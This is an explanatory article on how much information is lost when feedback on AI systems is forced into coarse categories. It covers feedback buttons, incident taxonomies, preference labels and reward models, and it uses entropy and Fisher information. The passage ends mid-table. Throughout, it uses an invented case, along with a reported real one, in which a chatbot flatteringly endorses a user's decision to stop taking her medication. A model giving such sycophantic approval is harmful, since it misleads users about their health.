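# How much information is lost when human feedback is forced into coarse categories

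## What a report is and how it gets reduced to a category

Organisations that build, run or regulate AI systems learn about many failures from the people who run into them. A *report* is anything a person sends to an *overseer* about what a system or another user did, from a single click to a long letter. The overseer is whoever has to act on the report, whether a developer, a moderator, the editor of a database or a regulator. Some reports are *free text*, written in the reporter's own words. Many channels instead ask for *categorical feedback*, which must take one of a fixed list of values, such as a thumbs up or down, a score or a menu item. Reducing an account to a category almost always loses information. How much is lost, and whether the loss matters, depends on the channel and on what the overseer wants to know.

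In an invented example, a woman takes daily tablets for epilepsy that make her drowsy. She tells a chatbot that she has decided to stop taking them, and it replies that it is proud of her for listening to her body. She had meant to ring her doctor first, but after that answer she doesn't bother. Five days later she has a seizure at work. Going back over the conversation, she remembers telling the same chatbot nearly the same thing in the spring, when it urged her to speak to a doctor before changing anything. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that a real user described on Reddit how ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication.

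If the woman writes to the developer, she can describe the drug, the praise, the phone call she didn't make, the seizure and the change since spring in a few sentences. An engineer could use nearly all of these facts. The change since spring, for instance, suggests a recent update, though chatbots also vary from one conversation to the next.

### The same complaint in four formats

Suppose she only presses the thumbs-down under the message. Other people press the same button because an answer was wrong, slow, preachy or too long, and nobody can tell from the thumb alone which it was. ChatGPT also lets her choose a category. OpenAI tells users to tap the thumb, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". The developer now knows that the complaint is serious. The category doesn't show that it is about medicine, though the prompts that follow may draw that out.

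A *preference label* records which of two answers a person preferred. The woman, or a paid labeller reading her conversation, might see two replies side by side: reply A congratulates her warmly, while reply B congratulates her and adds that her doctor ought to know. Picking B produces the label "B over A", which doesn't record whether B was chosen for mentioning the doctor or just for being better written. The label also isn't evidence that B was good. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer only has to beat the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

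Developers train models on these labels. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer uses many comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The developer then trains the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward-model step as turning qualitative feedback into a single number. A labeller's reason for preferring B can still affect the reward model, but only as part of a pattern across comparisons. If labellers keep choosing answers that mention a doctor, the reward model can learn to score such answers higher, even if no one wrote down why.

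An abuse form gives the woman a list of categories to choose from. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, filled in OpenAI's web form. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* states that they picked "Violence and self-harm", and then "Suicide and self-harm" or "Eating disorders". None of these describes a woman who stopped taking her tablets because a chatbot encouraged her to. *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, from the French developer Mistral AI, advises people who are unsure to choose the closest category. If the options above were the only ones, following that advice would put her report under self-harm.

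Her other option is a *residual category*, such as "other" or "something else", for cases the list doesn't name. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, observed that these appear almost anywhere people choose between categories, as "none of the above", "not applicable" or "etc." Choosing "other" avoids a false label, but an overseer then learns only that none of the listed categories fit.

If a journalist writes about the seizure, the case may also reach an incident database, where editors or software give it codes from a *taxonomy*, a fixed list of defined categories. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out one such taxonomy, developed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It puts both the seizure and the 346 deaths in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes under "harm to physical health or safety". MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*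 uses 13 harm categories and rates each on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. This separates a seizure from an air disaster, but not a seizure that followed flattery from one that followed a wrong dosage.

To fix the fault behind an incident, an overseer needs a code for its cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taxonomies of harm from taxonomies of why an incident occurred, and argues that a database can usefully hold both. A health regulator may only need to know that somebody got hurt, but the engineer who has to fix the chatbot needs to know why.

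### Four points at which information drops out

A person with a complaint may never report it. The woman liked the chatbot's answer on the evening she read it, and if she had rated it then, she would probably have pressed the thumbs-up. She has no complaint until five days later, and to report it she has to find the conversation, find a form and decide that the effort is worth it. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023), a study of people who flag posts on social media, describes flagging as voluntary labour in which the reporter works through several screens and has to fit the concern into labels that the platform wrote in advance.

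Someone who reports a problem may find that no option on the form fits. They can then pick a wrong label, pick "other" or give up. A wrong label does further harm because it adds a false case to the count of another problem.

The organisation may keep only part of what it received. In Anthropic's early work on RLHF, labellers marked their preference on an eight-point scale and could add notes on the conversation. Lambert writes that reward model training nonetheless reduced the scale to a binary signal, so a labeller who found B far better supplied the same signal as one who found it barely better. Incident databases also shorten reports. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors for a neutral description of about 500 characters, which would certainly include the seizure but probably not the spring conversation.

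The omitted details can determine whether the case counts at all. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The woman had already decided to stop, so a sceptical editor could say it would have. The best evidence against this is the phone call she dropped after reading the answer, which a thumb, label or harm code can't record.

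An analyst may then count categories without reading the reports behind them. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show how many incidents fall under each value of fields such as the sector where the incident happened, and the values include "other" and "unclear". The woman's case would raise one of these counts by one. An analyst can recover the detail lost at this step because the database keeps the source documents, but can't recover an account the woman never wrote.

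How much is lost at each point also depends on what is sent with the category. A thumbs-down usually comes with the conversation. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a thumb, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for its commercial products, under which the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. A developer who receives the woman's thumb this way can read the praise in full. The abandoned phone call and the seizure happened away from the screen, so they are missing unless she mentioned them. The spring conversation is also missing, because Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback and doesn't combine it with a person's other conversations. This protects her privacy but also hides the only comparison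 that suggests the model may have changed.

An incident form can arrive with almost no information. On its separate web form, *Report Content*, OpenAI asks for links "where available" and warns that it may not be able to act without enough information. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers need to know the model, its version and the product the person used to reach it in order to fix a flaw, yet many forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name. So choosing "dangerous health advice" inside the chat may lose little, while the same choice on a web form with no link loses nearly everything. Information theory can measure that difference in units called bits.

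### Why organisations use categories anyway

The most obvious reason to reduce reports to categories is their volume. If even a tiny share of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users wrote a complaint, there would be more than any staff could read. Language models can do some of the reading, and MIT uses one to assign the harm codes in its tracker, but the output is still a set of categories.

Categories also make cases comparable. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, argue that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing repeats as the structured information attached to it. A researcher who wants every case of medical harm can't search for one phrase, because journalists will have used different ones. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge the trade-off, describing their framework as a balance between adding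 detail to capture what makes an incident particular and grouping similar incidents together.

Categories also help people respond quickly. FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone reporting abuse material is sent to the proper authorities, and the other two answers determine the next questions. Legal deadlines can also depend on categories. Sidhu and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, a company has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Someone therefore has to categorize the event before anyone knows which deadline applies.

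Low effort for the reporter may be the most important benefit of coarse categories, because information from people who never report can't be recovered. Someone who would never write a paragraph may still click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. But although more people report, each report contains less information. Longpre and colleagues encountered this conflict when they consulted both reporters, who wanted a simple form, and recipients, who wanted enough detail to act on.

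Privacy is another reason to keep categories coarse. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to hold a sufficient number of reports. In the woman's account, for example, the epilepsy, the seizure at work and the date would be enough for a colleague to recognise her.

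### Counting and discovering

Overseers use reports for two jobs. *Counting* means tracking a problem that already has a name, for example by checking whether complaints about dangerous health advice went up this month or whether one model draws more of them than another. *Discovering* means noticing a *novel failure*, a kind of failure that the taxonomy in use has no category for when the first reports arrive.

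A well-defined category is enough for counting, and letters would mostly slow the count down. The overseer needs the woman's case to be counted with similar cases, and her particulars don't affect the total. Discovering a new kind of problem does depend on those particulars. If no one at the developer has yet thought of flattery as a hazard, the menu won't list it, and her complaint will go under health, self-harm or "other". The developer could still notice from a jump in one of those totals that something has changed, but somebody would have to read the complaints to find out what.

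The taxonomy also has to stay fixed for one year to be compared with another, but it has to change to keep up with new failures. Sidhu and colleagues list this conflict as an open problem in the field. They note that a taxonomy based on AI methods and drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". MIT started with ten categories based on CSET's and has already had to add psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

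American banks have used both structured and free-text forms for decades. They must file a highly structured Currency Transaction Report for any transaction above $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering one. A later rule added the Suspicious Activity Report, which has free-text fields with room for pages of background. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon judge the newer form messier and harder to analyse but much better at catching new problems, though they offer this as an illustration and give no measurements. The Suspicious Activity Report also contains many categorical fields, which the US Treasury updates as new trends emerge, so its advantage can't be attributed to free text alone.

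## Measuring the information a category discards

Information theory measures the information in a report by how much uncertainty the report removes. The unit is the *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a developer knows that one of four equally likely faults caused a complaint, two well-chosen yes-or-no questions will always identify the fault, so the developer is missing 2 bits of information.

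### Entropy and mutual information

An answer that everybody expected is worth less than a surprise. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, which comes to 1 bit for a probability of a half, 2 bits for a quarter and 3 bits for an eighth. The *entropy* of a report, written H, is the average over all the values the report could take:

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

If a chatbot's users press thumbs-up in 95% of their ratings, each thumbs-up carries only 0.074 bits, because the developer already expected it. A thumbs-down carries 4.32 bits but makes up only 5% of ratings. The average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits per rating. If users pressed the two buttons equally often, the average would be 1 bit, the highest possible with two options.

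A menu of k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a menu of 14 carries at most 3.8 bits. It reaches that maximum only if reporters use every option equally often. If 60% of them pick the same option and the rest are split evenly among the other 13, it carries about 2.5 bits.

Entropy has a serious flaw as a measure of feedback, which is that it counts noise. Someone who picks from the 14 options by drawing lots produces the full 3.8 bits of entropy and no information about anything. *Mutual information* corrects for this. It is the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and it equals the uncertainty before the report minus the average uncertainty left afterwards:

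I(cause; report) = H(cause) − H(cause, once the report is known)

Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the better one, and a labeller's preference label picks the better one 75% of the time. Before the label arrives, the developer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which answer is better. Afterwards the odds are 75 to 25, which have an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the label has removed 0.19 bits of uncertainty. The label appears to carry a full bit in the dataset because labellers choose each side half the time, but about four-fifths of that bit is noise.

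### What is lost depends on the question

Suppose the four faults are flattery, a wrong dosage, a needless refusal and a slow reply, all equally common, and the complaint form has two options. People affected by flattery or a wrong dosage choose "harmful", and people affected by the other two choose "unhelpful". The form can discard all, some or none of the relevant information, depending on what the overseer wants to know.

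| What the overseer wants to know | Bits needed | Bits the form supplies | Bits lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of the four faults was it? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Was the answer harmful? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Was it flattery? | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Given that it was harmful, was it flattery or a wrong dosage? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A regulator counting harmful answers loses nothing here. An engineer trying to separate flattery from bad dosages gets nothing, from exactly the same clicks.

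The general rule is the *data processing inequality*. If an editor reads an account and turns it into a code, the code can't carry more information about the cause than the account did:

I(cause; code) ≤ I(cause; account)

The two sides are equal when someone who knows the code would learn nothing more about the cause from the account. Statisticians call such a code a *sufficient statistic* for the question. For example, the number of heads in a series of independent coin tosses is sufficient for estimating the coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. Similarly, a monthly total of thumbs is sufficient for estimating a steady approval rate, but not for finding out whether approval fell after an update on the 14th, because that depends on the order.

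The inequality compares an account with something later derived from it, so coding a news article for an incident database can't add information to what the article contains. It doesn't show that menus generally capture less than letters, because a person filling in a menu works from her experience, not from a letter she has already written. A form with a field for the model's version may capture a fact that most letter-writers would leave out.

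Shannon's measure of information also ignores the work of reading. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with mathematics problems. A problem with one right answer already determines that answer, so the solution adds no Shannon information, even though someone still has to work it out. The paper contrasts this with *usable* information, which depends on what a given reader can extract and which processing can increase. Ten thousand letters contain more Shannon information than the table of codes an editor draws from them, but a regulator with only an afternoon to read will probably learn more from the table.

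### Cutting a scale in two

Many categories come from dividing a scale, and in these cases statisticians can calculate exactly how much information is lost. Suppose each user privately judges an answer's quality on a fine-grained scale, the judgements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the developer wants to know their mean. If users report their full scores, the developer can average them. If they report only whether the score fell above or below a cutoff, the developer has to estimate the mean from the percentage on each side.

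The relevant measure is *Fisher information*, which describes how tightly observations pin down an unknown number. It isn't measured in bits, but it translates directly into how many reports the developer needs. Let z be the distance from the mean to the cut in standard deviations, φ(z) the height of the bell curve at the cut, and Φ(z) the share of judgements below it. The share of the Fisher information that survives is

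φ(z)² / [Φ(z) × (1 − Φ(z))]

With the cut at the median, φ is 0.399 and Φ is 0.5, so the share of information kept is 0.159 / 0.25, which is 2/π, or 64%. The developer needs π/2, or 1.57, times as many reports to estimate the mean as precisely as with full scores. Moving the cut away from the median lowers this share, because fewer people are close to the cut and a small shift in opinion moves fewer of them across it.

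| Position of the cut | Reports on the larger side | Fisher information kept | Reports needed to replace one full score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the median | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 standard deviation out | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 1.64 standard deviations out | 95% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 2 standard deviations out | 98% | 13% | 7.6 |

The thumbs-up/thumbs-down rating that users mark positive 95% of the time belongs in the third row. If opinions followed a bell curve, it would keep a little over a fifth of the information that a full score carries about average quality.

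Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, proved that for normally distributed data no scheme that takes one bit from each observation can do better than 64% in large samples, even if each bit may depend on all the bits before it. A developer who doesn't yet know the mean can't place the cut there, but they showed that one adjustment is enough. The developer can collect some answers with a rough cut, estimate the mean, and move the cut to that estimate for everyone else. Without any adjustment, no fixed set of yes-or-no questions reaches 64% for every possible mean. For feedback forms, this suggests asking a question that about half of users will say yes to, so "Was this better than the answer you usually get?" may work better than "Was this acceptable?"

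Kipnis and Duchi also considered the case where all the observers can confer before sending anything. A group of n people with n bits between them could average their judgements and send the average, rounded very finely, and in large samples they would lose nothing. The penalty therefore comes from compressing the judgements separately before combining them, not from having only one bit per person.

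Statisticians call this practice dichotomisation and have criticised it for decades. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) considers tests of whether two normally distributed variables are related. Cutting one variable at its mean weakened the test about as much as discarding 38% of the cases, and cutting both was like discarding 60%. The 38% differs slightly from the 36% implied by 2/π because Cohen measured the power of a test rather than the precision of a mean. He conceded that a weakened effect may still be statistically significant in a large enough sample. This matters more for a chatbot with millions of ratings than for the behavioural scientists he was writing for, whose samples were small.

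In *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, the statistician Erik van Zwet (2026) describes work with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell on 21,435 randomised clinical trials, of which 14,211 had a yes-or-no outcome and 7,224 a numerical one. The yes-or-no trials enrolled more people on average but still had larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The researchers conclude that trial designers compensate for the poorer outcome measure, but not enough. These results fit the theory that cutting a numerical scale in two loses information, but the comparison can't isolate that effect because different trials study different things and some outcomes really are yes-or-no.

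Making a yes-or-no decision well can require finer data than yes or no. People often defend yes-or-no data on the grounds that the final decision is yes-or-no anyway, since a doctor either treats or doesn't, and a developer either withdraws an update or leaves it up. A commenter on van Zwet's post replies that a track coach either picks a runner or doesn't, but still wouldn't want a stopwatch that read only "fast" and "slow".

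Altman and Royston (2006) note in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups. For a normal distribution cut into equal-sized groups, four groups keep 86% of the Fisher information about the mean and five keep 90%. A five-point scale therefore keeps most of the information in a full score, provided that people use all five points.

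A coarser rating can still collect more information overall if enough additional people use it and they resemble the people who would have filled in the full scale. A thumbs-up/thumbs-down button with its cutoff at the median needs 1.57 times as many users as a full rating scale to collect the same information, and it may well attract that many. With the cutoff two standard deviations from the median, it would need nearly eight times as many, which is much harder to achieve.

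### Loss that more reports can't repair

The calculation so far assumes that the developer knows how widely opinions spread. A developer who doesn't know this faces a worse problem, because a difference in spread can look like a difference in average. Another commenter on van Zwet's post described two groups that both average zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. With the cut at −0.5, 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall below it. An analyst who saw only those percentages might wrongly conclude that the second group was worse off on average.

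A third group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of −0.25, also has 40% below the cut. A rise in a chatbot's thumbs-down share from 31% to 40% could therefore mean that its answers had become slightly worse for everybody, or that they had become far more erratic while staying just as good on average. A developer would respond very differently to these two changes, but even a billion thumbs would establish only that the share was 40.1%, not which change had happened. Letting users also mark answers that scored above 0.5 would distinguish the two cases, because about 40% of answers would be marked if they had become more erratic and 23% if they had all become slightly worse.

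Statisticians say that such causes are not *identifiable* from the data. If two causes produce every category with the same frequency, each report is equally likely under both, and the mutual information between cause and reports is zero however many reports there are. Suppose that complaints about flattery and complaints about outdated drug guidance both end up as 60% "health", 25% "self-harm" and 15% "other". Nobody could tell the two causes apart from the categories alone, though the woman whose chatbot praised her for stopping her epilepsy tablets could explain in one sentence that the problem was flattery.

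The condition also fails if the frequencies differ even slightly, which helps overseers with a lot of data. If flattery produced "health" 62% of the time instead of 60%, around 6,500 reports, all from one fault or the other, would be enough to tell which fault it was, with a one-in-twenty chance of error. Real streams of reports mix many faults together, and a new fault may make up only a small part of a large category. Overseers then need many more reports to detect it, but the loss is still not permanent.

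Preference labels can suffer from either problem. Adding labellers reduces noise. If each labeller is right 75% of the time and they err independently, the majority vote of eleven is right about 97% of the time. But if all eleven prefer the better-written answer to the safer one, adding more labellers with the same taste won't help.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, tested how much can be learned by collecting more feedback of several kinds. In their simulations, an agent moves around a grid and must work out what its teacher values. Each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible values, and the researchers measured how many remained. They compared demonstrations of the right route, comparisons between two routes, corrections of the agent's route, and an emergency stop.

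With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most possibilities, because one demonstration implies that the chosen route beats every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because a teacher who can compare any two routes eventually ranks all of them. Larian and colleagues also proved that some uncertainty can remain after unlimited feedback of every kind if it all comes from one environment. If no route on a grid forces a choice between two things the teacher cares about, nobody can learn which matters more without using a different grid.

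In a version of the task with lava, when the researchers drew feedback at random, the agent learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons. This was because teachers pressed stop just before the agent walked into the lava, while two randomly chosen routes seldom differed in whether they touched it. These results assume a teacher who never makes mistakes and values that add up in a simple way, so the rankings of feedback types may not carry over to people rating chatbots. Still, the lava result suggests why one thumbs-down at the moment of failure might be more informative than a more detailed comparison of two harmless answers.

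### Choosing a better question

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) quantify how much faster someone learns from categories that reveal more. Their learner tries something, receives feedback in words, and tries again. It never sees its score, so it has to infer from the feedback what would score well.

The learner begins with a set of *hypotheses*, each a description of the problem complete enough to fix both the score of any attempt and the feedback on it. Xu and colleagues make three assumptions:

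- The learner can work out what score any attempt would earn if a given hypothesis were true.
- The learner has a *hypothesis verifier*, which takes an attempt, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns zero if the three are consistent and a penalty if they aren't.
- The feedback is unbiased, in the sense that the true hypothesis has the lowest average penalty, or ties for it.

Like a test in software development, the verifier catches hypotheses that the evidence contradicts, but it doesn't certify that a hypothesis is right. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner guesses heads. Feedback of "match" eliminates the hypothesis that heads never comes up and leaves the other two. If the feedback were "miss, and the coin seems tail-heavy", a good verifier could eliminate more.

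Xu and colleagues measure how hard a problem is under a given type of feedback by its *transfer eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which each attempt's score is still uncertain given the feedback on the earlier ones. An attempt's score counts as uncertain if two hypotheses predict scores for it that differ by more than a small tolerance, even though one of them fits the feedback that the other would generate on every earlier attempt. If the dimension is small, a few pieces of feedback leave little uncertainty about the scores of other attempts. The researchers also built an algorithm, HELiX, and proved an upper bound on how much score it forgoes while learning. The bound grows with the square root of the dimension.

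Their main example is a reasoning problem with L steps and S options at each step, where only one complete sequence is correct. The table gives their result for four types of feedback, first in general and then for 10 options and 5 steps, which makes 100,000 possible sequences. The last two columns come from direct counting, for a learner that starts with a random guess and never repeats a step it knows to be wrong.

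| Feedback on each attempt | Dimension grows no faster than | With S = 10, L = 5 | Most wrong attempts possible | Bits in the first reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the whole sequence is right | S^L | 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.0002 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 | 45 | 0.52 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |
| The full solution | a constant | a constant | 1 | 16.6 |

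A learner told only that its answer is wrong has to try whole sequences one by one. If it is also told where the first mistake is, it can fix that step before moving on to the next, trying at most nine wrong options at each. The number of options then adds up across the steps instead of multiplying. A correction also supplies the right option, so the learner doesn't have to search within each step.

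The position of the first wrong step is a category with six fixed values, steps 1 to 5 and "no mistake". It can carry up to 2.6 bits, compared with up to 1 bit for a right-or-wrong judgment of the whole sequence. In the first reply, it carries nearly 3,000 times as much information as that judgment, because the learner already knew that the whole sequence was almost certainly wrong.

Extra options aren't essential, and adding them can matter much less than changing the question. "Is the whole sequence right?" and "Is this step right?" are both yes-or-no questions, so each answer gives at most 1 bit, but asking the second question about one step at a time finds the solution in at most 45 answers.

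For the chatbot case, the closest equivalent might be asking users to mark the first message that went wrong. This would take one click and narrow an engineer's search through a long conversation. A list of positions works when the fault has a position that the reporter can see. The woman could have marked the message that praised her, but not the update that may have caused it, because the update isn't a message in the conversation.

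The dimension also isn't a reliable forecast of how many reports an overseer needs. The entries are upper bounds that ignore constant factors. Xu and colleagues point out that the dimension isn't a lower bound, since feedback that names the best action makes a problem trivial even when the dimension is infinite. They prove that, by this measure, feedback is never harder to learn from than scores if the verifier can use it to tell apart any two hypotheses that differ in score. That condition and the assumption of unbiased feedback are both demanding. A reporter who regularly blames step 3 for a mistake made at step 1 would mislead the learner, and more detail would make this worse.

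The paper's experiments don't test the table, because they don't compare one type of feedback with another. Xu and colleagues had a language model play Battleship and Minesweeper with written feedback. HELiX, an algorithm that considers several hypotheses at once, scored higher than a method that reasons through only one, which is evidence for the algorithm.

### How many bits a reward supplies

Model training can show how much a learner can do with very few bits. In the reinforcement learning now common for mathematics, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that the answers contain no useful signal without the marks. If the model writes k answers to a problem and each mark has entropy H(R), the useful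 information is k × H(R) bits, which is at most k bits because each mark has only two possible values.

The experiment on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, used four sampled answers per problem. Each answer was marked right or wrong, so each pass over a problem supplied at most 4 bits. For a model that gets 76% of its answers right, the limit is about 3.2 bits. At 95% it falls to 1.1, because nearly every answer is marked right and the marks are therefore easy to predict. The actual amounts are lower, because a problem that the model always solves supplies no information.

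Morris and colleagues compared this with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. A worked solution contains far more bits than a handful of marks, but nothing in it separates the reasoning that matters from incidental wording. They suspected that a model that could change very little would do better if trained on the marks. They froze a model with about 7.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) and trained only 13 new ones, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning on the marks raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while fine-tuning on solutions raised it to 83%.

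Length is a poor measure of the useful information in feedback. A 2,200-character letter takes 17,600 bits to store as plain text, against 3.3 bits for a score out of ten, but most of the letter's bits encode spelling, grammar and politeness. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the feedback and whatever the overseer wants to know. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Morris and colleagues didn't measure the relevant bits in the worked solutions, and they acknowledge that the methods also differed because the model hadn't written the solutions itself.

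A model can improve even after feedback that contains no information. Mao and colleagues trained models on rewards assigned by coin toss, independently of the answers, and proved that such rewards carry zero bits about which answers are correct. One partly trained version of OLMo-2 nevertheless gained an average of 26.8 percentage points on newly generated arithmetic problems, from a start of 13.5%. Half of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. The researchers attribute the result to what the starting model can already do and to the information about the task in its prompt. They trained another version on questions made of random text. Its accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% when that instruction was also removed. An earlier version, from the end of the first stage of training, gained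 only 4.3 points from random rewards but 79.5 from correct ones, so nearly all of that model's improvement depended on the information in the rewards.

Across twelve later versions of the model, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. An improvement in test scores is therefore a poor measure of how much information the feedback contained, unless the experimenters also train a copy of the same model on random feedback and subtract its gain.

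## What preference labels leave out when models are trained

A program can mark a mathematics answer right or wrong, but it can't mark most of what people ask chatbots. For those requests developers train reward models on preference labels, usually with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

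P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores predict an even split. If A leads by 1.1, the model expects 75% of labellers to choose it, and a lead of 3 raises that to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its *log-loss*, which for each label is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.05 if the chosen answer leads by 3, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 3.05 if the rejected answer leads by 3.

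The formula does not include how much better the chosen answer was, why the labeller chose it, or who the labeller was. It also has no way to represent a tie.

The fitted scores still differ by varying amounts, because the gap between two answers depends on how many labellers agree. If 75 of 100 labellers choose A over B, the log-loss is lowest when A's score is 1.1 higher than B's. If all 100 choose A, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the final gap depends on incidental settings such as when training stops. But the level of agreement doesn't measure how much the difference between the answers matters. Almost everyone prefers an answer with a typo corrected, though the correction hardly matters. An answer with a warning that could prevent a seizure might be chosen only 60% of the time, because some labellers find the warning preachy.

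### Ratings that developers collect and then drop

Anthropic reduced its labellers' eight-point ratings to a binary signal, and Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) found similar practices in other well-known projects in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*. In two OpenAI projects, one on summaries and one on researched answers, and in Meta's Llama 3, labellers rated pairs of outputs on graded scales. The developers then cut the ratings to two or three levels before training the reward model. OpenAI's project on researched answers counted a tie as half a vote for each side, while the other two projects gave no weight to pairs rated about equal.

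Llama 3's labellers could rate an answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than another. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta merged "significantly better" with "better" and discarded everything else. The labellers had already spent time on the discarded comparisons, though a developer could argue that marginal preferences are mostly noise.

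To estimate how much extra answer levels help, Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method averaged the answers, and the other trained a small neural network on them. When the researchers cut the answers to two levels, the network needed about 17 people to predict as well as averaging did with 18. With five levels, it needed 44% fewer people than averaging did. The reduction was 29% when the task was to predict the share of people on each side, which is closer to what a reward model learns.

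The network could use the fact that a habitually harsh worker had been harsher than usual, while averaging effectively reduces each answer to above or below a cutoff. A developer who collects ratings on a finer scale and then averages them therefore gains much less. The size of the saving may not carry over to chatbots, because these were survey answers and every worker answered every question.

Liu and colleagues suggest a way to keep the graded ratings in training. An ordinary label is 1 if A is better and 0 if B is better. They allow any value Z in between and weight the log-loss to match:

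−Z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

A tie becomes 0.5, and "slightly better" might become 0.75. The method requires that, for any pair of answers, the labels average out to the share of the population that prefers answer A. To help meet this requirement, Liu and colleagues propose telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer this answer.

Under that condition, they proved that finer labels never do worse than binary ones on *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. A binary label is like the toss of a coin weighted by Z, and a finer label is less random. With unlimited data the randomness averages out and both kinds of label favour the same reward model, so the benefit of finer labels is that the developer needs fewer of them.

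Liu and colleagues tested this on two small language models, and measured accuracy on a benchmark that differed from the training data.

| Labels used in training | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact value of Z | 81.9% | 87.0% |

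Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. On fresh pairs from the same source as the training data, going from two levels to five improved results by less than half a percentage point. The labels were also simulated. A larger reward model supplied the "true" Z, and the researchers used it to generate labels that met their condition exactly. Real labellers may use "slightly better" to mean many things.

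Even a perfect Z wouldn't solve the problem of the typo and the seizure warning, because Z measures the share of people who prefer A, not how much they gain from it. Feedback is *ordinal* if it only ranks answers and *cardinal* if it also measures how much better one is than another. Finer preference labels make the ordinal information less noisy, but they don't make it cardinal.

### Two groups and one reward

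Suppose labellers compare three replies to the woman who has decided to stop her epilepsy tablets. One reply praises her, one warns her, and one does both. Sixty per cent of the labellers assume she has already agreed the change with her doctor, so they want the reply to encourage her. The other 40% assume she has told nobody, so they want it to warn her. The table shows how much each group values each reply out of 10, and the rewards that Bradley-Terry training would fit if labellers compared every pair equally often.

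| Reply | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise only | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% | +0.27 |
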